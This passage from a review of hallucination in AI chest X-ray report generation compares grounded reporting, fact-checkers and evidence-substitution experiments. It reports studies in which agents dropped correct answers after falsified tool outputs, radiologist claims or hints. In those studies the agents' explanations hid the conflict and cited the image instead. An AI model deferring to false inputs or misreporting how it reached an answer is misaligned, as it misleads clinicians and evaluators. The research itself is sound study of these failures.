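| Grounding | 68.8% | 90.6% | 80.2% | 76.6% |
| Spatial | 33.5% | 34.2% | 37.1% | 23.8% |

Bannur and colleagues interpret the logical scores on GR-Bench as a low rate of hallucinations and omissions. However, the reference report did not support roughly half of the findings that MAIRA-2 located on the image. The share of boxed sentences that the reference supports is spatial precision divided by grounding precision, which is 0.50/0.71 = 0.70 in the example. For MAIRA-2, this share is about 49% on GR-Bench and 46% on PadChest-GR. These figures are approximate because the published scores may be averages over reports. Sentences without boxes, many of them about normal anatomy, raised the overall score.

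A sentence that RadFact marks as unsupported is not necessarily a fabricated finding. RadFact rejects a correct finding if one detail is wrong or if the radiologist's report omits the finding. It can also miss an error. A MAIRA-2 draft with a logical precision of 1.0 described the aorta as "unchanged" although the patient had no earlier study for comparison.

MAIRA-2's grounding recall on GR-Bench was higher than its precision, which suggests that its boxes were often too large. An oversized box covers the radiologist's box, which raises recall, but most of its area may lie outside the radiologist's box, which lowers precision. The training data may explain this, since most of the grounded examples came from a dataset with larger boxes than those in GR-Bench.

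### Whether citing regions reduces false findings

No controlled comparison has shown that citing image regions lowers the rate of hallucination. Bannur and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained a version of MAIRA-2 without boxes and had it and the standard model write ordinary reports on MIMIC-CXR. The RadFact logical score was 50.5% for the version trained with boxes and 51.2% for the version trained without them, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Learning to draw boxes therefore made little difference to the text. But neither version drew boxes during this test, so the results don't show what happens when a model has to cite a region for each finding.

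In *CURE*, Messina, Villa and colleagues (2026) ran the same trained MAIRA-2 with and without boxes on 3,155 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The table gives their scores on the CheXpert labels, measured against the reference report. The last two columns give the number of findings per 100 true ones, estimated from precision and recall.

| MAIRA-2 | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct findings | False findings |
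|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With boxes | 0.639 | 0.397 | 0.489 | 40 | 22 |
| Without boxes | 0.578 | 0.533 | 0.554 | 53 | 39 |

When instructed to draw boxes around findings, MAIRA-2 reported about 42% fewer false findings and 26% fewer correct ones. This is the most favorable result for grounding, but the instruction also changes the kind of report the model writes. MAIRA-2 learned grounded reporting from other hospitals' reports, after GPT-4 had removed clinical interpretations from them. When Bannur and colleagues applied the same kind of editing to MIMIC-CXR reports, it deleted over 96% of the mentions of pneumonia. A model trained on such text will rarely report pneumonia, whether or not the patient has it. A fairer test would train models on the same sentences with and without boxes.

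Asking a model about a particular region can even encourage false findings. Messina and colleagues had MAIRA-2 and their own model, CURE, locate and describe six parts of the chest in 300 examples each. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite compared the descriptions with the radiologists' reports. MAIRA-2 hallucinated an abnormality in 26.5% of its descriptions and CURE in 8.8%.

| Region | MAIRA-2 | CURE |
|---|---|---|
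| Left clavicle | 59.0% | 1.0% |
| Right clavicle | 62.7% | 1.0% |
| Heart outline | 2.0% | 25.7% |
| Left lung | 12.0% | 7.0% |
| Right lung | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| Spine | 12.7% | 6.3% |

CURE's advantage comes entirely from the clavicles. Across the other four regions, the average is 9.3% for MAIRA-2 and 12.7% for CURE. Messina and colleagues suggest that MAIRA-2 learned to associate marked regions with disease because most phrases in its box-drawing data describe abnormalities. They trained CURE, based on MedGemma-4B, on descriptions of both normal and abnormal regions.

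In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built ARIVE, a model that instead inspects a region before describing it. ARIVE surveys the whole X-ray, selects a region such as the left lung, receives the visual evidence from that region, and writes an interpretation. It repeats this for other regions, then composes the report. The team compared four ways of training the model on MIMIC-CXR. GREEN, one of their measures, compares matched findings with clinically significant errors, including false and missed findings.

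| Training | GREEN | RadGraph F1 | F1 on 14 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.335 | 0.243 | 0.537 |
| Written reasoning | 0.314 | 0.227 | 0.545 |
| Reasoning with image regions | 0.320 | 0.236 | 0.550 |
| Reasoning with image regions, then rewards | 0.360 | 0.271 | 0.603 |

Written reasoning lowered scores on GREEN and RadGraph. Adding image regions recovered some of the loss, but training on reports alone still produced higher scores on both. The best version was also trained with rewards for accurate boxes and findings. Its lead over the reports-only version may come from the rewards for findings, which could also be used to train a model that cites no regions.

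More accurate boxes did not reliably come with more accurate reports. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for correct labels in the final report, the overlap between ARIVE's boxes and the reference boxes rose from 0.474 to 0.493, while F1 fell from 0.545 to 0.526 on a test set of abnormal X-rays. When Bannur and colleagues trained MAIRA-2 without ordinary reports, its grounding precision rose from 68.2% to 74.3%, but its logical precision fell from 73.5% to 68.9%.

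Some newer work improves report writing and box drawing without connecting them. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) optimized the two separately. Their model, RadVLM, scored 32.7 out of 100 on GREEN, compared with 21.3 for MAIRA-2, but its reports did not have to cite image regions.

### Supplying the patient's earlier X-ray

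MAIRA-2 can also receive the patient's previous X-ray and report, which gives it a basis for comparisons it would otherwise have to invent. Bannur and colleagues measured the effect on 2,181 MIMIC-CXR test cases that had an earlier study, using reports without boxes. They also varied whether the model was given the current report's "comparison" section, where the radiologist notes which earlier images were available. They used Llama 3 70B to detect drafts that mentioned a comparison.

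| Training | Supplied when writing | Drafts with a comparison | Logical precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With earlier study and comparison section | both | 85.6% | 52.6% |
| | comparison section only | 72.9% | 51.5% |
| | neither | 38.6% | 45.5% |
| Without either | neither | 75.8% | 50.6% |

Training with earlier studies made MAIRA-2 less likely to write comparisons when it had nothing to compare. Without the earlier study or the comparison section, 38.6% of its drafts still mentioned a change or an earlier image, about half the rate of a model that had never received either. When MAIRA-2 received the comparison section without the earlier study, it wrote comparisons in 72.9% of drafts, apparently because the text implied that an earlier X-ray existed.

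Supplying the earlier study barely changed the overall share of supported sentences, which was 52.6% with it and 51.5% without it. It did help the model identify conditions, raising average F1 over the 14 labels from 0.392 to 0.437. The count of comparisons does not measure whether they were correct, so a model given an earlier X-ray may still describe the change wrongly.

PadChest-GR could cause the same problem in grounded models. In studies without a linked earlier image, 323 findings still have a label such as "stable" or "improving". A model trained on these sentences learns to draw a box around a change it could not have seen.

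### What the position of a box reveals

A box might help an evaluator tell a misread image from an invented finding. Suppose a draft reports a pneumothorax that is not there. If the box surrounds a skin fold, the model probably misread the fold. If it surrounds an unrelated part of the abdomen, the model may have invented the finding and placed the box arbitrarily. Both inferences are sensible first guesses, but either can be wrong.

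A model can find a suitable place for a sentence that did not come from the image, so a plausible box does not prove that the model misread the image. Bannur and colleagues showed this by giving MAIRA-2 sentences from radiologists' reports and having it add only the boxes. On GR-Bench, the boxes had a pixel precision of 68.7% and a recall of 84.1%. Because radiologists had written the sentences, the boxes could not show how MAIRA-2 would have arrived at them. The same skill would let it place an invented effusion at the base of a lung, where effusions usually collect. The training data encourage this, since the radiologists who annotated PadChest-GR also drew boxes for existing sentences.

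In one published example, MAIRA-2 put its box roughly around the left clavicle and reported a fracture that the patient did not have. The request to describe the bone probably prompted this finding. The example alone looks like a misreading, but MAIRA-2 hallucinated abnormalities in about 60% of clavicle descriptions, and healthy clavicles surely do not look broken that often.

In another case, MAIRA-2 wrote that a previously noted pneumothorax had cleared and drew a box around the whole right lung. The model had received no earlier X-ray, but the stated reason for the exam mentioned a "previous pneumothorax". Bannur and colleagues think the sentence probably came from that text, so the evidence record explains it better than the box does.

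A badly placed box does not prove that the model invented the finding either. When the reference supported MAIRA-2's sentence, the sentence's box still failed the 50% rule in 31% of cases on GR-Bench and 20% on PadChest-GR. Some of these boxes failed because radiologists disagree about where to draw the edges. A model can also misread a real structure and then place the box badly.

ARIVE inspects image regions before it reports findings, so the regions could influence those findings. Its final reports are also highly faithful to its written inspections, which fully supported 572 of 597 claims in 100 reports and contradicted 2. But this agreement doesn't show how a false finding entered the inspection. Huang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, write the training examples from finished reports, so ARIVE learned from reasoning written to fit a known conclusion. Covering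 a region and running the model again would test more directly whether a finding depended on that region.

The record of inspected regions may still be useful to doctors. One radiologist reviewed 100 of ARIVE's reports with the X-rays and found clinically significant errors in 8. Two weeks later, the same radiologist reviewed them again with the inspection record as well, and found such errors in those 8 and 3 others. The median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. The radiologist may have found the additional errors because of the second look or the extra time, rather than the record.

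### A checker trained on altered findings

Other developers leave the report-writing model unchanged and check the finished draft. *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Reyes et al., 2024) reported that detecting and correcting errors this way improved report quality by over 40%. A later version, described in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes et al., 2025), also predicts where each finding should be.

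The checker's training data combines real findings from radiologists' reports with altered copies. For a finding of edema, for example, one copy changes it to "no edema", another changes its location, and a third replaces it with a condition missing from the report, such as a lung cyst. These changes produced over 27 million false examples. Given an X-ray and one finding from a draft report, the checker predicts whether the finding is real and its correct location. A program then compares the predicted location with the one in the draft.

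False examples greatly outnumber real ones, so the accuracy figures need a baseline. The third column of the table shows the accuracy of a program that calls every finding false, assuming the test sets have the same mix of real and false examples as the full datasets.

| Dataset | Checker's accuracy | Always "false" | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome, gold set | 92% | 85% | 0.54 |
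| MS-CXR | 94% | 92% | 0.53 |
| ChestX-ray8 | 92% | 87% | 0.57 |
| VinDr-CXR | 90% | 73% | 0.49 |

The checker clearly beats this baseline on VinDr-CXR but only narrowly on MS-CXR. The altered examples may also be easier to recognize than the errors of a good report-writing model, which tend to be plausible for the patient. Some of the supposedly false examples may be true. If a radiologist omitted a patient's atelectasis from the report, the training method could add it as a substitute finding and teach the checker to reject it.

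Mahmood and colleagues then estimated the errors in drafts from seven report generators, once with the checker and once with the true findings and locations. The two sets of estimates had a concordance correlation of 0.997, where 1 means identical values. They conclude that the checker could replace the ground truth in clinical use. But applying the formula to their published averages, one for each generator on each of four datasets, also gives 0.997. Such close agreement between averages shows that the checker can compare report generators, but it is much weaker evidence that the checker can assess a single report, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected findings can cancel out in an average. The checker also does not detect omissions or errors in severity.

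### Checking a draft against a checklist or classifier scores

A checker can also work without the image if another model describes the image for it. Its verdict then depends on that description and on how it treats findings the description doesn't mention. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model fill in a checklist of 12 findings and a second model judge report sentences from the checklist alone. Some sentences ruled out a finding that the checklist didn't mention, such as "no pleural effusion" when the checklist didn't mention effusion. When these sentences agreed with the patient's report labels, Gemma-3-4B accepted 1% of them and Phi-4-mini accepted 97%.

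Treating every unmentioned finding as absent raised acceptance of correct denials to at least 97% for every checking model except Gemma, but the models also accepted 90% to 98% of the wrong ones. The checklists contained little useful information at first. Their Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 if the image makes no difference to the verdict) was only 2% to 4% on unseen patients. Training the checklist model raised the index by about 12 percentage points, as measured with the two checkers not used in the training.

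Classifier scores avoid these gaps for the conditions the classifier covers, because each condition gets a score even when it is absent. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, published in November 2026, describes RAD-LINTER, which compares a report with scores for nine conditions. It uses Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model fine-tuned for the task. Scores above 0.6 count as high and those below 0.2 as low. RAD-LINTER flags a report that affirms a low-scoring condition, or that denies, omits or expresses uncertainty about a high-scoring one.

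The researchers built each test case from two real reports and two real sets of scores. One report affirms a condition such as atelectasis and the other does not. One set of scores is high for that condition and the other is low. Pairing each report with each set gives two consistent pairs and two inconsistent ones, so a checker that ignores either the report or the scores can get only half right. RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of 524 pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that searched for keywords and negations. On a second test, which included reports that automatic labelers had interpreted differently, the figures were 93.4% and 75.3%.

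These results measure how well RAD-LINTER reads reports, not how well it finds clinical errors. The scores came from different patients than the reports, so the correct answer depended only on whether the report and the scores agreed. Three-quarters of the main test concerned atelectasis or an enlarged heart, and none of it concerned pneumothorax. The test also left out scores between 0.2 and 0.6 for the condition being tested.

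Agreement with a classifier is especially weak evidence when the drafting system used the same classifier. Suppose a patient has an effusion, atelectasis and an enlarged heart. The classifier detects the effusion and the enlarged heart, misses the atelectasis and wrongly reports edema. The table shows how a checker with RAD-LINTER's thresholds would treat a draft based on the classifier's scores.

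| Condition | True? | Score | Draft | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | yes | 0.9 | affirmed | passes correctly |
| Edema | no | 0.8 | affirmed | passes, although it is an inherited error |
| Pneumothorax | no | 0.1 | affirmed | flagged correctly as unsupported |
| Atelectasis | yes | 0.1 | affirmed | flagged, although it is true |
| Enlarged heart | yes | 0.7 | not mentioned | flagged correctly as an omission |

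The checker flags the fabricated pneumothorax but passes the edema, because the draft and the check both rely on the same false classifier score. If the report writer had looked at the X-ray and correctly left out the edema, the checker would have flagged an omission. Even a perfect checker of this kind measures only whether a report matches the classifier's output, and a system that revised reports in response to its flags would repeat the classifier's mistakes more consistently.

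A separate classifier could catch the edema error unless it made the same one. Two classifiers trained on similar images and labels might often make the same mistakes. The same X-ray can mislead even quite different models, which may be why FactCheXcker's classifier confirmed nearly all of one model's false mentions of breathing tubes.

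## Experiments that replace the evidence with correct or false findings

Comparing a draft report with a classifier's findings doesn't establish whether either is correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the evidence themselves. If they give the report-writing model only correct findings, any remaining errors must arise during writing. If they give it a finding they know to be false and the draft repeats it, the error came from the evidence.

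Suppose a patient has an effusion and an enlarged heart. The classifier reports an effusion and edema, and the draft mentions an effusion, edema and a pneumothorax. The researchers replace the classifier's output with the true findings and run the writer again. If the edema disappears and the pneumothorax stays, the edema came from the classifier and the pneumothorax from the writer. They can also add a false rib fracture to the correct list. If a fracture appears in the next draft but not the previous one, it came from the list.

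These inferences are clearest when the report-writing model doesn't receive the X-ray, because it can then neither misread the image nor use it to reject a false finding. A finding usually counts as "correct" if it appears in the radiologist's report, which may be incomplete. Idoko and colleagues gave LLaVA mismatched reports, which served as false evidence, but each report contained many findings. Changing a single finding makes the source of an error easier to trace.

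### GPT-4V with the true conditions supplied

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet*, tested image reading and report writing separately in two OpenAI models, GPT-4-vision-preview (2023) and GPT-4o (2024). Newer models have replaced both, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

GPT-4o first wrote reports directly from the X-rays of 800 studies in MIMIC-CXR, IU X-ray and CheXpert Plus. On MIMIC-CXR, its F1 over the fourteen CheXpert labels ranged from 0.134 to 0.273, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.473 for the best specialized system. When asked only to list the conditions, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.161, so most of the errors were present before it wrote a report.

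Jiang and colleagues also tested whether these lists depended on the X-ray. They grouped the patients by true condition and compared how often GPT-4o named each of 13 conditions in each group. A chi-squared test showed no significant difference between the groups (66.05 with 144 degrees of freedom, p = 1.00), and the researchers concluded that GPT-4o was not interpreting the images meaningfully.

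That conclusion is slightly too strong. If the lists were unrelated to the images and the groups were independent, the statistic would average about 144, so 66 is suspiciously low. The groups probably looked too similar because a patient with several conditions belonged to several groups. In a separate comparison of individual conditions, 5 of 12 did vary with the patient's true condition.

For the substitution, the researchers put the true positive and negative conditions in the prompt, so GPT-4o no longer had to find them in the image. They compared GPT-4o with Llama-2-7B, a text-only model they had fine-tuned on pairs of labels and impressions. The table shows the results for impressions on MIMIC-CXR.

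| Measure | GPT-4o, from the X-ray | GPT-4o, from true conditions | Llama-2, from true conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for affirmed conditions | 0.123 | 0.879 | 0.923 |
| F1 for affirmed conditions, five common ones | 0.152 | 0.972 | 0.957 |
| F1 for denied conditions | 0.038 | 0.639 | 0.703 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.077 | 0.105 | 0.286 |
| Uninferable content | 0.587 | 0.427 | 0.710 |

When GPT-4o was given the true conditions, it affirmed most of them and added few others, so most of its earlier errors about these conditions came from misreading the X-ray. CheXbert, which extracted the labels from the drafts, may have caused some of the remaining errors. F1 was 0.972 for the five common conditions and must have averaged about 0.83 for the other nine, which include the labels that CheXbert identifies least reliably, such as lung lesions and changes in the lung's lining other than effusion.

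Supplying the findings reduced uninferable content much less, only from 0.587 to 0.427. A different prompt, which explained the conditions but left GPT-4o to find them in the image, lowered the rate more, to 0.359. This kind of fabrication therefore seems to depend more on how the prompt describes the task than on whether the model is given the findings. Llama-2 had the highest rate, presumably because it was trained on real impressions, which often compare the image with an earlier one.

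Reports with a low rate of uninferable content can also be inaccurate. Llama 3.2 90B, an open vision-language model from 2024, had a rate of only 0.049 when it wrote from the X-rays. Jiang and colleagues explain that it wrote little except the names of conditions, most of them wrong.

Two radiologists then rated impressions for 50 of the MIMIC-CXR cases. They could see the X-ray but didn't know who or what had written each impression. The GPT model in this comparison was GPT-4-vision-preview, not GPT-4o. Both language models generated their impressions from the true conditions. The last three columns are average scores out of 5.

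| Writer | Clinically usable | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologist | 50 of 50 | 4.86 | 4.87 | 4.92 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2 | 46 of 50 | 4.16 | 4.42 | 4.94 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 36 of 50 | 3.63 | 3.49 | 3.80 |

Correct findings were thus not enough to produce a usable report in 14 of GPT-4-vision-preview's 50 cases, partly because the fourteen labels contain no locations or sizes. A model that receives only "lung opacity" can leave the description vague or make up the missing details.

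One published case shows both responses. The labels were an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a lung opacity and atelectasis, with no pneumonia. GPT-4-vision-preview repeated them, added only that the opacity could have various causes, and scored 3 for accuracy. Llama-2 described a stable postoperative chest and an increased opacity behind the heart that probably reflected atelectasis. Its draft scored 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, although the labels included nothing about surgery, a change over time or a location behind the heart.

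The original radiologist had placed the opacity above the raised right side of the diaphragm. The X-ray may have shown signs of an operation, since the patient had pacemaker leads, but Llama-2 never received the image, so its details could have been correct only by chance. Radiologists who judge only whether a report seems to match the image may therefore rate fabricated details higher than an honest but vague description.

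### When the writer only has to copy

Fabrication can be much rarer when the source contains all the details the report needs. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to convert radiologists' German free-text reports into structured ones. The model chose a German template and filled in its fields, entering "not mentioned" where the original report had no information.

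Five radiology residents compared 513 of the structured radiography reports with the originals and flagged unsupported content in 5 of them (1.0%). Only 43 of the 513 were chest reports, too few to give a reliable rate for chest reports alone. Other mistakes were much more common, and the residents corrected 1,609 of the 9,888 fields (16.3%). A radiologist also examined the 50 radiography reports that differed most from their corrected versions. The main error was incomplete transcription in 31, wrong or misplaced text in 16, and a hallucination in 1.

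The 1.0% is not directly comparable with the rates for GPT-4o. Puttkammer and colleagues counted content as unsupported if it was missing from the original report, so they accepted a comparison with an earlier X-ray if the radiologist had written it. The residents also corrected only reports they considered the template suitable for. Still, the result shows that a language model can rewrite a complete report with very few inventions. The "not mentioned" option probably helped, because it gave the model something to write when it had no information.

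The rate can be higher than this even when the source is complete. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23–25% for four models that summarized reports on the removal of blood clots in stroke patients. About 45% of the hallucinations concerned which side the vessel was on. One model named arteries that were not in the source. At least two of the models had only 7 billion parameters, compared with 117 billion for gpt-oss-120B, which may explain part of the difference.

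A newer experiment repeats the correct-findings test with ten models from late 2025 and early 2026, but uses CT and breast MRI instead of plain X-rays. In *ABRA*, Maksudov, Curran and colleagues (2026) had agents operate the viewing software that radiologists use. In one version of each task, the agent had to read the images. In the other, it couldn't open them but could query a simulated detector that always returned the correct answer.

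| Task | Score when reading the images | Score with the perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining lung nodules on CT | 0.00–0.25 | 0.69–1.00 |
| Filling in a breast MRI report | 0.06–0.64 | 0.58–1.00 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, for example, rose from 0.02 to 1.00 on outlining nodules and from 0.64 to 1.00 on the breast reports. Maksudov and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is image reading, not tool use. The scores with the detector are weak evidence about free-text reports, though, because the agent only had to submit what it had received.

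Some models failed even when given correct evidence. Gemini 3 Pro always queried the detector for the breast reports but submitted no report in 42% of cases. Kimi K2.5 changed the lesion's location within the breast in 62% of its reports, though some of these changes may have been only differences in wording, since the scoring program required an exact match. Kimi still scored 0.94 because location counted for only a tenth of the total, so a high average score can hide a frequent writing error.

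### False findings given to four Claude models

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, August 2026) tested whether a false finding could make an agent abandon a correct answer. It used 20 yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a public set of questions about radiology images.

In the first phase, the agent answered from the image alone and gave a one-sentence explanation. In the second, the researchers kept that answer word for word in the conversation, added a claim that stated the opposite of the truth, and asked for a final answer. In one condition, the claim was the output of an image-analysis tool that the agent could call, and in another it was a quotation attributed to a radiologist. Nobody warned the agent that the claim might be false.

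The main measure was

abandonment rate = correct answers changed to wrong ones / answers correct in the first phase.

Leaving out the questions that an agent first got wrong means that its initial misreadings cannot inflate the rate.

| Model | Correct in the first phase | Abandoned after false tool output | Abandoned after false radiologist claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 16 (88.9%) |
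| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (42.9%) | 12 (85.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20.0%) | 13 (86.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (7.7%) | 10 (76.9%) |

Opus 5 almost never followed the false tool output, but it changed most of its correct answers when the same claim came from a supposed radiologist. Whenever a model followed the tool on a question, it also followed the radiologist's claim on that question.

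The low rate for Opus 5 may come from ignoring the tool rather than from better judgment. It gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, compared with 4 of 20 for Haiku 4.5. An agent that ignores its tool doesn't repeat the tool's errors, but it also gains nothing when the tool is right. Opus 5 was also no better at reading the images, since it answered 72.2% of the questions correctly without a tool, compared with 90.0% for Haiku 4.5. With the false tool output, Haiku's accuracy fell by 75 percentage points.

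Some agents never saw the false tool output because they didn't call the tool that returned it. Sonnet 5 called it in only 8 of its 15 eligible cases. The other 7 count as resistance in the table, even though Sonnet 5 never saw the false output in those cases. It abandoned its answer in 3 of the 8 cases in which it did (37.5%).

The difference between the columns does not prove that the models trust radiologists more than software, because the radiologist's claim appeared as prose in a user's message, while the tool's appeared as structured data after a request. The models may discount tool outputs in general or defer to the user. To separate these explanations, Roy and colleagues propose two further tests, one that puts a machine's claim in the user's message and one in which a tool retrieves a radiologist's claim.

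The sample is also very small, though the researchers had planned to use 251 questions. The published rates are uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points in either direction. All four models came from Anthropic, their reasoning settings differed, and Opus 5 lost six of its runs to server overload. The large difference between the two conditions for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 is more reliable than any single percentage.

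A larger test on chest X-rays suggests that false text also misleads models other than Anthropic's. *MC-CXR* (2026) reports that misleading preliminary notes changed 78.1% of the answers that ten vision-language models had given correctly from the image alone. About 85% of the changed answers matched the note's false suggestion. Across all types of misleading text, 74.6% of the changed answers matched the suggestion, compared with 17.6% for misleading images. Errors caused by false text therefore tend to be recognizable as copied from it, while an error caused by a misleading image may look like an ordinary misreading.

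Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead human readers. Roy and colleagues describe a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received some deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was correct. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%.

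Telling the agent to verify automated findings against the image seemed to help. The abandonment rate after false tool output fell from 83.3% to 50.0% for Haiku 4.5, from 42.9% to 21.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.0% to zero for Sonnet 5. With so few questions, none of these reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The results are consistent with the modest benefit that Lou and colleagues found with CXRAgent's validator, which is also a set of instructions to the same model.

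### Explanations that hide the source of an error

The explanations in the Claude audit would have misled anyone trying to trace these errors. An AI judge, Sonnet 5, checked whether the agents mentioned that the claim conflicted with their own reading. Eleven combinations of model and condition produced abandoned answers. In ten of them, no explanation mentioned the conflict, and in the eleventh, 2 of 13 did. Depending on the combination, 66.7% to 100% of the explanations cited the image as the basis for the wrong answer. After false tool output, 40% of Haiku's explanations did not mention the tool.

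In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both sides of the diaphragm had a normal dome shape, with no flattening to suggest overinflated lungs. After the false claim, it described the same image as showing overinflated lungs and the loss of that dome shape, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". The second answer does mention the radiologist, but a reader who saw only that answer would think the model had independently confirmed the finding.

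Suppose the same thing happens in a full report: a classifier wrongly reports edema, and the writer repeats the finding and describes hazy lungs to justify it. An evaluator who relies on this explanation would record a perception error by the writer, because the explanation appears to describe the image. The evaluator could trace the edema to the classifier by checking the tool log. Without checking the log, the developers might try to improve the writer's image reading and leave the faulty classifier in place.

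A tool log isn't conclusive either, because it shows what the writer received but not whether the writer used it. Opus 5 usually gave the same answer whatever the tool returned, so some of its errors would have matched a false tool output by coincidence. The more direct test is to remove or reverse the finding and run the writer again. This is possible only if the system has stored the complete evidence, including the text of any retrieved reports.

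The agents might have disclosed more conflicts if the researchers had asked about them, but the researchers deliberately didn't, because the question could have changed the answers. The one-sentence explanations also left little room to mention a conflict. No human checked the AI judge's labels. Even so, the plain contradiction about the diaphragm is a good reason not to treat an explanation as a record of how the model reached its answer.

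In *RadAgent*, Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on chest CT, where an agent's notes did somewhat better. RadAgent starts with a draft from CT-Chat, a vision-language model for CT scans. It works through a checklist, calls up to ten tools and keeps notes on what it finds. Its language model, Qwen3-14B, had extra training in using the tools.

For each of 1,000 scans, the researchers picked a condition and added a true or false hint to the request, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification." They measured robustness as the share of originally correct predictions that stayed correct after a false hint. For predictions that changed to match a hint, they also measured how often the system acknowledged the hint's influence. They call this second measure faithfulness, but it measures disclosure of that influence, not agreement with the evidence record.

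| Measure | CT-Chat alone | RadAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that survived a false hint | 58.9% | 83.7% |
| Hint-driven changes that the output acknowledged | 0.0% | 37.0% |

When given false hints, RadAgent abandoned 16.3% of its correct predictions, compared with 41.1% for CT-Chat. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the difference to RadAgent's tool outputs, which gave it evidence against the hints. That is plausible, but RadAgent also had a different language model and extra training, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. The 16.3% is not comparable with the much higher rates in the Claude audit, because RadAgent wrote a full report and received the hint before answering.

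CT-Chat's 0.0% partly reflects its format, since it produces only a report, which has no natural place to explain that a finding came from a hint. RadAgent could have disclosed the hint's influence in its notes but didn't in 63% of cases. The true share of undisclosed cases may be higher, since the researchers treat the 37.0% acknowledgment rate as an upper limit. Another AI model identified the acknowledgments, and its labels agreed with a second model's on 91% of a sample from RadAgent.

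### Faithful descriptions of shuffled findings

A writer that repeats its evidence perfectly will repeat false evidence too. The breast MRI study *Reading the Mask* demonstrates this with a system in which the writer never sees the scan. A program measures the outlined tumor and converts the measurements into standard terms for its shape, margin and uptake of contrast dye. Llama 3.3 70B then turns these terms into prose. The study measures faithfulness as

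faithfulness = fields the text states correctly / fields in the record.

Here "correctly" means only that the text matches the record, so the score stayed at 1.000 even when the researchers shuffled the terms in 150 records and made the descriptions clinically meaningless.

The researchers also changed one term at a time, 575 times in all, and had Llama write a new description after each change. Every change appeared in the new text, so a single false finding would have produced an inherited error every time. Llama had no image that could contradict the record, whereas the Claude models did and sometimes departed from the record.

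Ordinary mistakes passed into the descriptions in the same way. Each of the 1,506 patients had two tumor outlines, one from an expert and one from a segmentation program. The terms from the two outlines agreed 83.2% of the time when graders considered the program's outline good, but only 54.9% when they judged that it had missed the tumor, not far above the 42.2% expected from pairing different patients. Faithfulness over all the descriptions was 99.98%, and the few apparent failures were mistakes by the program that checked the text. A hospital that monitored only faithfulness would therefore not notice if the outlines got worse.

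Faithfulness detects errors Llama makes when writing. Removing the ten sample descriptions from the prompt lowered the score to 0.728, mostly because Llama left terms out. The evidence was the same, so the change to the prompt caused the omissions.

### Dividing GPT-4o's errors between reading and writing

The results from Jiang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much of GPT-4o's inaccuracy came from each step. When it wrote from the X-ray, its F1 of 0.123 was 0.877 short of a perfect score. With the true conditions, it was 0.121 short. If writing accounts for the same 0.121 in both cases, the shares are

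writing: 0.121 / 0.877 = 14%

reading: (0.877 − 0.121) / 0.877 = 86%.

This subtraction assumes that GPT-4o makes the same writing errors whether its findings are right or wrong, which may not be true. Given a false finding of edema, GPT-4o could add an enlarged heart because the two often occur together. Correct evidence would remove both errors, so the subtraction would count both as reading errors, even though GPT-4o added the enlarged heart while writing.

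As a partial check, another prompt had GPT-4o list the conditions first and then write the report from its own list. F1 was 0.195 for the list and 0.172 for the report, so writing lowered F1 by 0.023, compared with 0.121 when GPT-4o was given the correct conditions. Both losses are about 12% of the starting score. This is only a rough comparison, because the 0.172 comes from findings sections and the 0.879 from impressions, and F1 is not a count of errors. But it suggests that writing loses a share of whatever reading gets right. If so, perfect writing would have raised the report's F1 only from 0.172 to 0.195, while perfect reading would have raised it to about 0.88.

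The same subtraction doesn't work for uninferable content. The rate of this content fell from 0.587 to 0.427 when GPT-4o was given the true conditions, so the subtraction would attribute 27% of it to misread images. But misreading an X-ray cannot produce a reference to a phone call with the patient's doctor. Supplying the conditions also changed the prompt, and the prompt alone can change how much of this content GPT-4o writes.

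## Experiments that hide the image or read the model's internal activity

Researchers can test a single vision-language model, which produces no evidence record to edit, by changing the image and seeing whether the text changes. If the model is open, they can also examine its internal activity before it generates text.

### Findings described without any image

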